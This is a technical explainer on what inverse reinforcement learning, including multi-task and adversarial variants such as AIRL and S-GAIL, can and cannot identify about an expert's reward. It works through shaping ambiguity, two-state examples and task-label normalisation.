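# Learning Reward Functions from Task-Labelled Demonstrations: What Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning Can and Cannot Identify

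## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and why one expert is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour, assuming that the expert is pursuing that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which is a score for each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. An experienced driver trades speed against comfort but cannot state how much weight each gets, so an engineer records the driving and tries to infer the weights. In the multi-task version, each recording, or demonstration, also carries a label for the task, such as "park" or "overtake".

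One can copy an expert without knowing the reward, but the reward is needed to predict what the expert would do if something changed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take this point from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a rule fitted to their old behaviour predicts their new behaviour badly. Similarly, predicting how a driver would handle a different road requires the driver's actual reward, because another reward that reproduces the driving on the old road may give wrong predictions on the new one. Demonstrations from one expert in one environment do not determine the actual reward, however many there are.

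### Policies, values and soft-optimal experts

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the dynamics (the probabilities of the next state s' given the current state and action), a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which one multiplies reward that arrives a step later. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted reward the policy can expect to collect from there on. The value of taking a particular action first is

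Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')],

where E averages over the next state. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s): how much better the action is than the value of the state it is taken in.

In the textbook version, the expert always takes a best action. Such an expert reveals very little about the reward, because the demonstrations give only inequalities stating that each observed action is at least as good as the alternatives. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it explains any behaviour. Even if the observer rules that out, many other rewards fit. For example, Cao and colleagues point out that one may assign any positive number to the observed action in each state and zero to all the others.

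Most of the theory therefore assumes a soft-optimal expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus in each state is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σπ(a|s) log π(a|s), and the temperature λ sets its weight. The value of a state then includes the bonus, and the best policy has a closed form:

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with the sum over actions,

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

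Every action has positive probability, and better actions are more likely. Taking logs of the second line shows that the advantage equals λ log π(a|s), which is never positive because V already contains the randomness bonus. Nearly everything below depends on this identity. For example, if an expert takes action a three times as often as action b in some state, then Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log 3, or about 1.1λ. Action frequencies therefore determine differences in value in units of λ, and the observer must know λ to recover their actual size. If λ is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, because doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged.

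*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that assuming an expert enjoys randomness is less odd than it may sound, because economists derived the same equations from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always picks the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent can see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with unit scale, the choice probabilities and the equation for Q are the same as those of a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, so no record of states and actions could distinguish the two models.

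Suppose the observer has unlimited data. If the expert can get from every state to every other, each state and action recurs infinitely often, so the observer can learn the policy π and the dynamics exactly by counting, but nothing else. The remaining problem is to work out algebraically which rewards have π as their soft-optimal policy.

### Potential-based shaping

Part of the answer predates the question. Take any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where s' is the state the step leads to. This is potential-based shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Along any path s0, s1, s2 and so on, the added terms sum to

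(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + … = −Φ(s0),

and no choice of actions alters the state one started from. For a soft-optimal expert the same thing appears in the formulas above: shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), their difference stays put, and the policy depends only on the difference.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the decision process, shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. For a soft-optimal expert at a fixed temperature, multiplying the reward does change behaviour, because a larger reward makes choices less random.

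Designers of reinforcement learning systems use shaping to speed up training, for example by letting Φ grow as the learner nears a goal. The same theorem is a problem for IRL, because an expert rewarded only for reaching the goal behaves identically to one who also receives a suitably balanced reward for every step towards it.

### The free numbers

For a soft-optimal expert in known dynamics, Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues describes the whole set of rewards that fit. Take a policy π that gives every action positive probability, and take any function v of the state whatsoever. Then

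r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

is the one reward for which π is soft-optimal and v is the value function.

If we take v as the value function, this reward gives Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s')] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the formula for the value of a state gives v(s) + λ log Σπ(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the value equation, and the policy formula returns π. Cao and colleagues complete the proof by showing that no other function satisfies the value equation. Conversely, rearranging the identity between advantage and λ log π shows that any reward that explains π has this form, with its own value function in place of v.

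The demonstrations determine the term λ log π(a|s). They do not constrain the other two terms, which together are potential-based shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state. Kang traces an equivalent result to the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who published it for discrete choice models in 2002. They showed that two rewards produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a shaping term of this kind.

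With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, since the last probability follows from the others, for a total of n(k − 1). This leaves n numbers free, one for the value of each state. With ten states and four actions, for example, the reward has 40 unknowns and the policy supplies 30 numbers, so ten remain free.

One of the ten is harmless, because if v is the same number c everywhere, the formula adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, which changes no decision. The other nine shift reward between states and actions. Suppose the driver slows down before a certain junction. High speed may be unpleasant there, which would be part of the immediate reward, or the driver may want to avoid what tends to happen after entering the junction fast, which would be part of v at later states. The driver acts on Q, which adds the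 two together, so a thousand more recordings of the same driver at the same junction would let us estimate the sum more precisely but not how much each part contributes.

### States the expert never reaches

The count assumes that the expert turns up in every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption and extend the theorem to continuous states and actions, for tasks of fixed length. Two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference is a shaping term plus an arbitrary change on state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero. (The potential may vary from one time step to the next, and is zero after the last.)

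In the finite setting, if m of the n states are unreachable, all k rewards in each of them, one per action, are free. This raises the number of free values from n to n + m(k − 1). With ten states, two of them unreachable, and four actions, there are 16 free values. Those in the unreachable states do no harm until a change, such as a new starting point or an unlocked door, lets the learner reach those states, where the learned reward could be anything.

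Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that all soft-optimal experts with the same dynamics and starting distribution have the same set of unreachable states, whatever their rewards. Each expert gives every action some probability, so the states it can reach depend only on the environment and where it starts. Demonstrations of a second task from the same starting states therefore cannot cover any states that were unreachable in the first, although a task label can add other kinds of information.

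The problem is worse in practice than the theorem suggests, because data are limited. A soft-optimal driver occasionally ends up in the ditch, so with unlimited data the observer would learn how the driver behaves there. But fifty recordings probably won't include any time in a ditch, in which case a neural network's reward for ditches is extrapolated from driving on roads.

### What a discriminator ends up with

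Much of the work on task-labelled demonstrations trains rewards adversarially, so it matters which reward in Cao and colleagues' family an adversarial method learns. The starting point is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). It is based on generative adversarial networks, where a generator trains against a classifier that is trained to separate the generator's output from real data. In GAIL, the generator is the learner's policy. The classifier, or discriminator, takes a state and an action and outputs D(s,a), the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the policy to make its state-action pairs harder to tell from the expert's.

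Let p be the frequency with which the expert produces a given state-action pair, discounted over time, and q the learner's frequency for the same pair. The discriminator maximises p log D + q log(1 − D) at each pair. Setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero gives

D = p/(p + q).

With the best discriminator in place, the policy minimises, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies, a measure of distance that is zero only when they coincide. GAIL can therefore imitate the expert exactly, at least in principle. When it does, p = q and D = 1/2 at every pair the expert visits, so a new learner trained on the discriminator's output would receive the same reward for all of these pairs. The training signal came from comparing the expert with the current learner, and it disappears once the two match. For this reason Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning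 Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

Their alternative gives the discriminator a fixed shape,

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

in which π is the learner's current policy, a known quantity, and f is the function to be learned. Chelsea Finn and colleagues had proposed the same shape for whole trajectories a year earlier; Fu and colleagues moved it to single steps because the trajectory version gave very noisy estimates.

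To find where f ends up, compare odds. The ideal discriminator has odds D/(1 − D) = p/q. Each frequency is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action, so p = ρ_E(s) π_E(a|s) for the expert and q = ρ(s) π(a|s) for the learner. The fixed shape has odds exp f(s,a)/π(a|s). Setting the two equal, the learner's policy cancels:

exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s) · ρ_E(s)/ρ(s).

Once the learner behaves like the expert, it also visits states as often as the expert does, so the last ratio becomes 1 and f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s). For λ = 1, this is the expert's advantage. The discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL, but here f must equal log π for that to happen, so f still contains the expert's log-probabilities when training ends.

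According to Kang, this result holds only if the learner has matched the expert and the discriminator is flexible enough to represent the ideal answer. Even then, Kang notes, f contains only the expert's action probabilities, which one could have estimated by counting. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a sharper result about min-max IRL, the formulation GAIL is based on. If the candidate rewards are all those of the form λ log p(a|s), for p in some class of policies, then min-max IRL is the same optimisation problem as fitting a policy from that class by maximum likelihood. This holds for finite samples as well as in the limit.

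In terms of Theorem 1, an unrestricted f picks out the member of the family with v = 0, which is r = log π_E. This is a legitimate reward, since π_E is soft-optimal for it, but it is the member least suited to a change of environment. Repeating the check from Theorem 1 with this reward gives every state the value log Σπ_E(a|s) = 0, regardless of the dynamics. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is therefore π_E in every environment with the same states and actions. For example, if the expert takes the left door, which leads to the goal, 95% of the time, and the right door, which leads to a pit, 5% of the time, the learned reward is −0.05 for left and −3.00 for right. If the goal and the pit are then swapped, a learner trained afresh on this reward walks into the pit 95% of the time. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the training environment.

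### Four levels of recovery

Whether any of this matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) offers a tidy way to put it. A source of data has an ambiguity, the set of changes to the reward that would leave the data as they are. An application has a tolerance, the set of changes that would leave its result as it is. The data suffice for the application if the ambiguity lies inside the tolerance. Four levels of recovery come up again and again in the literature, from the strictest to the loosest:

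1. Exact recovery. The learned reward equals the expert's, number for number.
2. Recovery up to a constant. The learned reward differs from the expert's by the same amount c everywhere. This raises every value by c/(1 − γ) and changes no choice.
3. The same optimal policy under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues call a reward with this property disentangled, and define it relative to a set of dynamics one cares about.
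4. The same optimal policy in the training environment only.

Observing one soft-optimal expert in one environment, with no restriction on the reward, guarantees only the last of these. That is enough for imitation in the same environment, where every reward in Cao and colleagues' family works equally well.

Recovery up to a constant and invariance under any dynamics are closely related. If two rewards depend only on state and action and give the same soft-optimal policy under every dynamics, they can differ only by a constant. In an environment where all actions lead to the same state, the shaping term cannot depend on the action, so neither can the difference between the rewards. In a second environment, the states form a ring, and one action keeps the agent in place while another moves it one state along. Since the difference between the rewards is the same for both actions, the potential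 must be equal at neighbouring states, and therefore at all states, so the difference is a constant.

The two levels are distinct for rewards that also take the next state as an input. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s), computed from the state actually reached, leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics because the terms cancel along every path, even though the resulting reward may be far from the original. This no longer holds when s' is predicted from the training environment and the added term is written as a function of s and a. Fu and colleagues give the deterministic case, r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s), where T(s,a) is the state that action a led to in training. If the dynamics then change, the added term is no longer shaping.

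Getting above the last level takes an assumption or data of another kind. A researcher may require that the reward depend on the state alone, or may observe experts with the same reward in several environments. Econometricians usually take a third route, which reaches exact recovery. They assume that in every state there is one action, the anchor, whose reward they already know. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance the anchor was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model from the start. If the anchor action a0 has reward zero, Theorem 1 turns into

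v(s) = γE[v(s')] − λ log π(a0|s),

with the expectation taken under a0. That is one equation per state for the n free numbers, and it has exactly one solution.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right for describing behaviour in the original environment, but seems too strong for predicting behaviour in a new one. If the assumed cost of replacing the engine is wrong in any state, the equation still has exactly one solution, and the resulting reward still reproduces the demonstrations perfectly. The demonstrations therefore cannot show that it is the wrong choice from the family of rewards that fit them.

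## A two-state example: what task labels add and what they leave open

Suppose the demonstrations come from several tasks, and each is labelled with its task c. The label stays fixed during an episode, so the expert has one policy π(a|s,c) per task, and the observer can count actions separately for each label. A two-state environment is enough to show what the observer gains. The numbers below are hand calculations, not published experimental results. They use the value equation and Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, which describes every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy.

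The agent is in state L or state R. In either state, it can choose "left", which leads to L, or "right", which leads to R. The discount factor is 0.5 and the temperature is 1. Task 1 gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in R and 0 for each step that begins in L. Task 2 swaps these rewards.

For task 1 the value equations are

V(L) = log(exp(0.5 V(L)) + exp(0.5 V(R))),

V(R) = 1 + log(exp(0.5 V(L)) + exp(0.5 V(R))).

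The logarithm is the same in both lines because the buttons do the same thing in both states, so V(R) = V(L) + 1. Substituting this into the first line gives V(L) = 0.5 V(L) + log(1 + e^0.5), so V(L) = 2 log(1 + e^0.5) = 1.948 and V(R) = 2.948.

In either state, pressing "right" is better than pressing "left" by 0.5 × (2.948 − 1.948) = 0.5. The expert therefore presses "right" with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.62. The advantages are the logs of the two action probabilities, −0.474 for "right" and −0.974 for "left". Task 2 is the mirror image, so the expert presses "left" with probability 0.62.

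### Pooling the tasks without labels

Suppose the observer mixes equal numbers of long demonstrations from the two tasks and discards the labels. The task 1 expert spends 62% of the time in R, and the task 2 expert spends 38%. So 62% of the recorded visits to R come from the task 1 expert, who presses "right" there with probability 0.62, and 38% come from the task 2 expert, who presses it with probability 0.38. The pooled frequency of "right" in R is 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53. By symmetry, the frequency of "left" in L is also 0.53.

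The average expert thus appears to slightly prefer staying put. A reward of log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 for staying, with nothing for being in either state, explains the pooled behaviour perfectly, even though neither expert had such a reward. This apparent preference arises because an agent found in R is more likely to be the one who likes R.

Potential shaping cannot account for the mistake. Shaping with a potential Φ raises the reward for staying minus the reward for leaving in R by 0.5(Φ(R) − Φ(L)) and lowers the same difference in L by the same amount, so the sum of the two differences does not change. That sum is 0.24 for every reward that fits the pooled data and zero for every reward that fits either of the real experts, so no reward that fits the pooled data also fits either expert.

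The pooled policy is also no use for imitation. An agent that copies it spends half its time in each state. In either task it collects 0.5 per step, the same as it would by pressing buttons at random, whereas the experts collect 0.62.

If the observer requires the reward to depend only on the state, they can at least detect that something is wrong. Cao and colleagues give a test for whether any state-only reward fits a policy. In this environment, each button has the same effect from L as from R, so the test checks whether the policy's log-odds of "right" over "left" are the same in both states. The task 1 expert passes, with log-odds of 0.5 in both, but the pooled expert fails, with 0.12 in R and −0.12 in L. If the observer ignores the failure and fits the best state-only reward anyway, the two figures cancel and the fitted reward is equal in L and R. The observer would conclude that the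 two experts had no preference between the states, although their preferences were strong and opposite.

The same problem arises with real populations. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) treat each person as a task. Their example is commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently and must all re-route when a train line closes. They tested their method on a grid of four rooms, a simulated highway and a simulated recommender system. Baselines that pooled everybody's data recovered rewards poorly. Pooling gave them more coverage of the state space, but only by ignoring the differences between tasks.

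### Guessing the labels instead

An observer could detect the mixing even without labels, because the pooled agent's behaviour depends on its history. It presses "right" with probability 0.53 after one visit to R, 0.56 after two visits in a row, and 0.58 after three. The probability rises because a longer run in R makes it more likely that the task 1 expert is acting. No single soft-optimal expert in this environment would show this dependence on history, since the current state contains everything relevant to its choice.

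A separate line of work uses such regularities to recover the missing labels. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines multi-task IRL in this harder form, where the trajectories are unlabelled and come from K reward functions, and K itself may be unknown. It calls matching trajectories to reward functions the data association problem. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, start by clustering the demonstrations by their features, then alternate between assigning demonstrations to rewards and refitting the rewards. They prove that the initial clustering already gives a near-optimal set of rewards if the kinds of behaviour are sufficiently separated. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also infers the number of intentions, adding a new reward model when the existing ones do not account for a demonstration. All its reward models share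 a network that turns states into features.

How much separation is needed depends on how long the demonstrations are. In the two-state example, each press of "right" multiplies the odds in favour of task 1 by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and each press of "left" divides them by the same amount. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the observer needs six more presses of one button than of the other, which takes about 25 steps on average with a 62–38 split. The observer would often assign a five-step demonstration to the wrong task, which would contribute to the same error as pooling. Labels remove the need for sorting, but even perfect sorting only recovers the labels, and some ambiguity remains when the labels are known.

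### One potential per task

With labels, one can apply Theorem 1 to each task separately. Every reward that fits the labelled demonstrations has the form

r(s,a,c) = λ log π(a|s,c) + v(s,c) − γE[v(s',c)],

where v(·,c) may be a different function of the state for every label. Tran and colleagues derive the same family, one task at a time, in the proof of their result on reward recovery. In the language of shaping, each task has its own potential Φ(s,c), and nothing in the data connects the potential of one task to that of another.

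A single task leaves n numbers free, one for each state, so K tasks leave nK. In the earlier case of ten states and four actions, 20 tasks have 800 unknowns. The demonstrations fix 600 of them and leave 200 open. This open fraction is a quarter of the reward, however many tasks are collected.

Each new task in the same environment keeps the dynamics fixed but adds a new reward to infer along with its new policy, so the extra data does not necessarily narrow down the rewards. By contrast, when several experts pursue the *same* reward in different environments, their policies add equations without adding as many unknowns.

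The demonstrations also leave open how the rewards of two tasks differ. Subtracting one learned reward from the other would remove the arbitrary part if both tasks had the same potential, but the potentials are independent, so their difference is again an arbitrary function of the state. In the example, subtracting the task 2 advantages from those of task 1 gives +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left", in both states. Subtracting the true rewards gives +1 in R and −1 in L, for both buttons. An analyst would conclude from the first result that the tasks differ in which button they reward, and from the second that they differ in which place they reward, although both sets of rewards fit all the demonstrations.

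### Swapping the buttons

Splitting the reward into two parts shows where the harm comes from. Let p be the extra reward for pressing "right" rather than "left", and q the extra reward for being in R rather than L. Every reward that fits the task 1 expert consists of such a p and q plus a constant. Pressing "right" earns p at once and q one step later, discounted by half, so the demonstrations give

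p + q/2 = 0.5

and say nothing else about either number. The true reward has p = 0 and q = 1. The advantage, used as a reward, has p = 0.5 and q = 0.

Now somebody swaps the wires, so that "left" leads to R and "right" leads to L. Going to R now means giving up p to gain q/2, and the log-odds of going there become q/2 − p. Rewards that agreed completely before the swap come apart:

| Extra reward for pressing "right" (p) | Extra reward for being in R (q) | Time in R before the swap | Time in R after the swap |
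|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 62% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 62% | 62% |
| −0.5 | 2 | 62% | 82% |

The reward in the first row is the advantage. A learner trained on it keeps pressing "right" 62% of the time and ends up mostly in L, where task 1 gives no reward, so it does worse than an agent pressing buttons at random. The learner in the last row overshoots, because its learned reward doubles the true value of R and penalises pressing "right". Larger values of q can bring the final column as close to 100% as one likes, and negative values can bring it as close to zero, so the demonstrations put no limit on the behaviour after the swap.

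Some predictions are safe despite this ambiguity. Suppose the wires stay the same, but the reward for pressing "right" falls by 0.2. This lowers p by 0.2 in every row of the table, so p + q/2 falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and every row still gives the same prediction, that the expert will press "right" 57% of the time. A known addition to the reward, in unchanged dynamics, has the same effect on every member of the family. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite econometric work that identifies classes of predictions that are robust in this way. Whether the ambiguity does harm therefore depends on what changes, and in this example it harms predictions about rewiring but not about the lower reward.

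Requiring the reward to depend only on the state sets p = 0, which forces q = 1, and the learner still reaches R after the swap by pressing the other button. This removes one of the two free numbers in each task. The other is a constant b added to both states, so the learned rewards for L and R are b₁ and 1 + b₁ in task 1, and 1 + b₂ and b₂ in task 2. In general, the restriction can reduce the nK free numbers to K, one per task, provided that the actions lead to sufficiently different states, a condition that the later discussion of adversarial IRL makes precise. The restriction also assumes that the expert has no preference between the buttons themselves. If the expert dislikes pressing "left", p is above zero, and setting it to zero gives the wrong q.

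### Assuming that tasks resemble each other

Labels do not link the tasks, but assuming that their rewards are similar might. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes running a single-task method on each labelled task in turn, and calls this naive because related tasks often have similar rewards. Exploiting the similarity reduces the number of demonstrations needed per task, which improves sample efficiency but not identification.

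Tran and colleagues arrange the log-odds of each action against a fixed reference action in a table, with one row per task and one column for each pair of state and action. They assume that the table has low rank, meaning that each row is a weighted sum of a few patterns. In the two-state example, with "left" as the reference, the row for task 1 is (0.5, 0.5) and the row for task 2 is (−0.5, −0.5), so a single pattern is enough. If the recordings of task 2 never included state R, the observer could still fill in the missing entry. Task 1 shows that the preference for "right" is equally strong in both states, and the recordings of task 2 in state L show that task 2's weight on this pattern is the opposite of task 1's.

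This works well in their experiments. With 128 tasks, the learned rewards for states that a given task's recordings had missed correlated with the true ones at 0.88 on the highway, 0.53 in the four rooms and 0.78 in the recommender. A comparable method that fitted each task separately reached 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18. (The true rewards in this comparison were first put through the normalisation described next.)

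Filling in the table gives the observer the policies, but these still leave nK numbers undetermined. Tran and colleagues determine them by choosing a weighting μ(a|s) over the actions and a function g(s), and assuming that the μ-weighted average of the reward equals g(s) in every state. This gives n equations per task, as many as there are free numbers, so the reward is unique. The anchor action is the special case where μ puts all its weight on one action.

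That reward depends on g. Suppose μ weights the two buttons equally and g is zero in both states. Then the average reward in R equals the average reward in L, so q = 0, and the method returns p = 0.5. This is the first row of the table, the one that fails when the buttons are swapped. Recovering the true reward for task 1 requires setting g to 0 in L and 1 in R, but choosing those values requires already knowing the true reward.

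Tran and colleagues also assume the same g for all tasks. If rewards depend only on the state, the average over actions is the reward itself, so a common g would mean that every task has the same reward. No choice of g fits both tasks in the example. The assumption seems much better suited to settings where each state offers some neutral option, such as skipping every recommended item, that is worth the same to everybody. Tran and colleagues list relaxing the shared normalisation as future work. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" even for a single task, and a shared g has to be right for every task.

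### Why success in one task cannot be compared with success in another

Suppose the state-only assumption is correct and the observer knows the rewards of both tasks up to the constants b₁ and b₂. This is enough to train a policy in either task, because adding a constant b to the reward only raises every value by the same amount, here 2b.

The expert's behaviour does not determine how the values of the two tasks compare. The value of being in R in task 1 is 2.948 + 2b₁, and the value of being in L in task 2 is 2.948 + 2b₂. If both constants are zero, the two successes are worth the same. If b₁ is zero and b₂ is 10, the expert would rather fail at task 2 than succeed at task 1. The expert behaves identically within each task in both cases. Because the expert cannot change the label, nothing it does can express a preference for one label over another. For example, a driver who parks carefully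 when told to park and overtakes carefully when told to overtake has not shown which instruction they preferred. The discussion of the rank test includes a general theorem about variables that, like the label, the agent cannot influence.

The observer can compare the size of the reward difference between R and L across tasks. If the reward for R is 2 higher than for L in a third task, the expert presses "right" with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.73, compared with 0.62 in task 1. As long as the expert has the same temperature in both tasks, the observer can conclude that the difference is twice as large in task 3 as in task 1. The observer still cannot tell whether R has a higher reward in task 3 than in task 1.

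This makes learned multi-task rewards unreliable for choosing between tasks. Suppose a household robot has learned rewards for washing up and for answering the door, and both become relevant at once. If it picks the task with the higher value, its choice depends on b₁ and b₂, which come from how the network was initialised or normalised, not from the expert's behaviour. Averaging rewards over tasks to get a single score for the robot avoids this problem if the mix of tasks is fixed, because the constants then add the same total to every policy's score.

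Watching the expert choose between tasks can reveal the difference between b₁ and b₂. Suppose that before each episode the expert picks task 1 or task 2, and a coin then decides whether the episode starts in L or R. Without the constants, both tasks have an expected value of (1.948 + 2.948)/2 = 2.448. If the expert makes this choice at the same temperature and gets no reward from the choice itself, adding the constants makes the log-odds of picking task 1 equal to 2(b₁ − b₂). If the expert picks task 1 in 73% of cases, the log-odds are about 1, so b₁ − b₂ is about 0.5. Task 1 therefore gives about half a unit more reward per step than task 2, a difference that had no effect on how the expert carried out either task.

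With K tasks, such choices fix K − 1 differences and leave one constant, shared by all the tasks, undetermined. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) notes that no amount of data on expert policies can determine this constant in a standard decision process. According to Cao and colleagues, determining it requires observing the reward or the value directly in at least one state.

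### When the agent can end the episode

All of this assumes that the episode continues whatever the agent does. If the agent can end it, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the incentive to continue, and so affects behaviour.

Give the task 1 expert a third button, "stop". The expert receives the reward for the current state as usual, the episode ends, and everything afterwards counts as zero. Let the rewards for L and R be b and 1 + b. Writing y for exp((V(L) − b)/2), the value equation becomes

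y² = 1 + e^(b/2) (1 + e^0.5) y,

and the expert presses "stop" with probability 1/y² in either state. For b = 0 this is 11%. For b = −1 it is 23%, and for b = 1 it is 5%. The ratio of "right" to "left" is 1.65 in all three cases, so the constant affects only how long the expert carries on.

An observer who sees the expert stop can therefore work out b. For b = 0, the frequencies of "right", "left" and "stop" are 0.553, 0.335 and 0.112. The log-odds of "right" over "stop" are half the value of R, so V(R) = 3.19, and adding log 0.112 = −2.19 recovers the true reward of 1, with no constant left over. Here "stop" serves as the anchor, and Kang mentions exit actions and outside options as natural anchors. If every task has a "stop" action, the rewards of all tasks are on one scale, and success in task 1 can be compared with success in task 2. But this holds only if ending an episode is worth the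 same in every task. If the expert goes home after task 1 but has to start another job after task 2, the scales do not match, and an observer cannot detect this from the action frequencies alone.

Demonstrations often have a fixed length, which leaves the constant in the learned reward arbitrary. This becomes dangerous when someone uses that reward in an environment where episodes can end early. A constant that is too low gives the learner a reason to end the episode, and in a driving simulator where a collision ends the episode, the quickest way to do that may be to crash. A constant that is too high makes the learner put off finishing a task that ends on completion. Using the advantage as the reward is particularly risky because all its values are negative. If a learner receives the task 1 advantages as its reward and "stop" gives zero reward, it stops 38% of the time at every step, compared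 with 11% for the expert it was supposed to imitate.

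## Situated GAIL: a task label given to an unrestricted discriminator

The simplest task-conditioned discriminator also learns the advantage as its reward. *Situated GAIL* (S-GAIL; Kobayashi, Horii and colleagues, 2019) extended GAIL to several tasks by giving the task label to both the policy and the discriminator. Newer methods have surpassed it, but many use the label in the same way.

### When only the policy receives a label

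*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) had already given a label to the policy alone. Its demonstrations were unlabelled and mixed several styles, such as overtaking a car on the left or on the right in a racing simulator. GAIL treats such a mixture as one expert. Its learner overtook on the right and then swerved left, which roughly reproduced the mixture of state-action pairs but neither manoeuvre. In InfoGAIL, the policy π(a|s,c) receives a code c, drawn at random for each episode, while the discriminator remains D(s,a).

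This set-up doesn't force the policy to use the code. In the two-state example, a policy that ignores c and stays put with probability 0.53 produces every state-action pair exactly as often as the two experts combined, so even the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Li and colleagues therefore train another network to predict the code from the behaviour, and reward the policy for making the code easy to predict. The codes then separated left from right. The added network classified 81.9% of the expert's state-action pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering algorithm and 90.8% for a supervised convolutional network.

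InfoGAIL suits experts who share a goal but differ in style. It cannot represent two goals, because D(s,a) gives one score to each state-action pair. Being in R is good in task 1 and bad in task 2, and no function of s and a alone can express both. The codes also have no fixed meaning, so a policy that did task 2 under code 1 and task 1 under code 2 would score just as well.

### Adding the label to the discriminator

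S-GAIL starts from labelled demonstrations. In each round it draws labels, runs the policy under them, and trains the discriminator to maximise

E_expert[log D(s,a,c)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s,a,c))].

The discriminator has the shape that Fu and colleagues introduced, with c added throughout:

D(s,a,c) = exp f(s,a,c) / (exp f(s,a,c) + π(a|s,c)).

The policy minimises the learner's average of log(1 − D) − log D, which equals log π(a|s,c) − f(s,a,c), so it maximises f plus an entropy bonus at temperature 1. Comparing odds as before, one label at a time, gives f(s,a,c) = log π_E(a|s,c) once the learner matches the expert. Kobayashi and colleagues state this result and identify f with the advantage A(s,a,c).

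The objective is an average over labels, and an unrestricted f can take any values for one label without affecting its values for the others. With unlimited data, a single S-GAIL run on K tasks therefore has the same optimum as K separate runs of the single-task method. Each task still has its own arbitrary potential, so all nK numbers remain free.

The label alone can add an arbitrary constant to f for each task. Suppose task 1 makes up two thirds of the demonstrations but only half of the learner's episodes. Label 1 is then evidence that a sample came from the expert, so f rises by log(4/3) = 0.29 at every step of task 1 and falls by 0.41 at every step of task 2. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the labels from the same distribution for the expert and the learner.

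### The entropy coefficient

Early in training, the learner's policy is close to random, and the discriminator can become so accurate that the policy learns little from it. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore introduce a coefficient β and let the policy maximise the average of

f(s,a,c) − (1 − β) log π(a|s,c).

This changes the learner's temperature from 1 to 1 − β. A high β early in training makes the learner copy the expert closely, and a lower β later lets it explore. With five demonstrations per task, a constant β of 0.6 gave slower learning but better final performance than a constant 0.9. Lowering β from 0.9 to 0.6 during training gave both fast learning and good final performance. Lowering it to zero worked well at first, but performance then fell, which Kobayashi and colleagues attribute to the policy becoming too noisy.

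The coefficient also affects what f means, because the identity between f and the expert's advantage assumes β = 0. A learner that has just matched the task 1 expert presses "right" 62% of the time. The advantages of the two buttons differ by 0.5. At β = 0.6 the temperature is 0.4, so the learner's best log-odds are 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and it shifts to pressing "right" 78% of the time. It then visits R more often than the expert does, and training the discriminator lowers f there. When training settles, f contains the expert's log-probabilities plus the log of the ratio between the expert's and the learner's visits to each state. This extra term comes from the mismatch in temperature and doesn't reflect what the expert wanted.

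### Unique behaviour and unique reward

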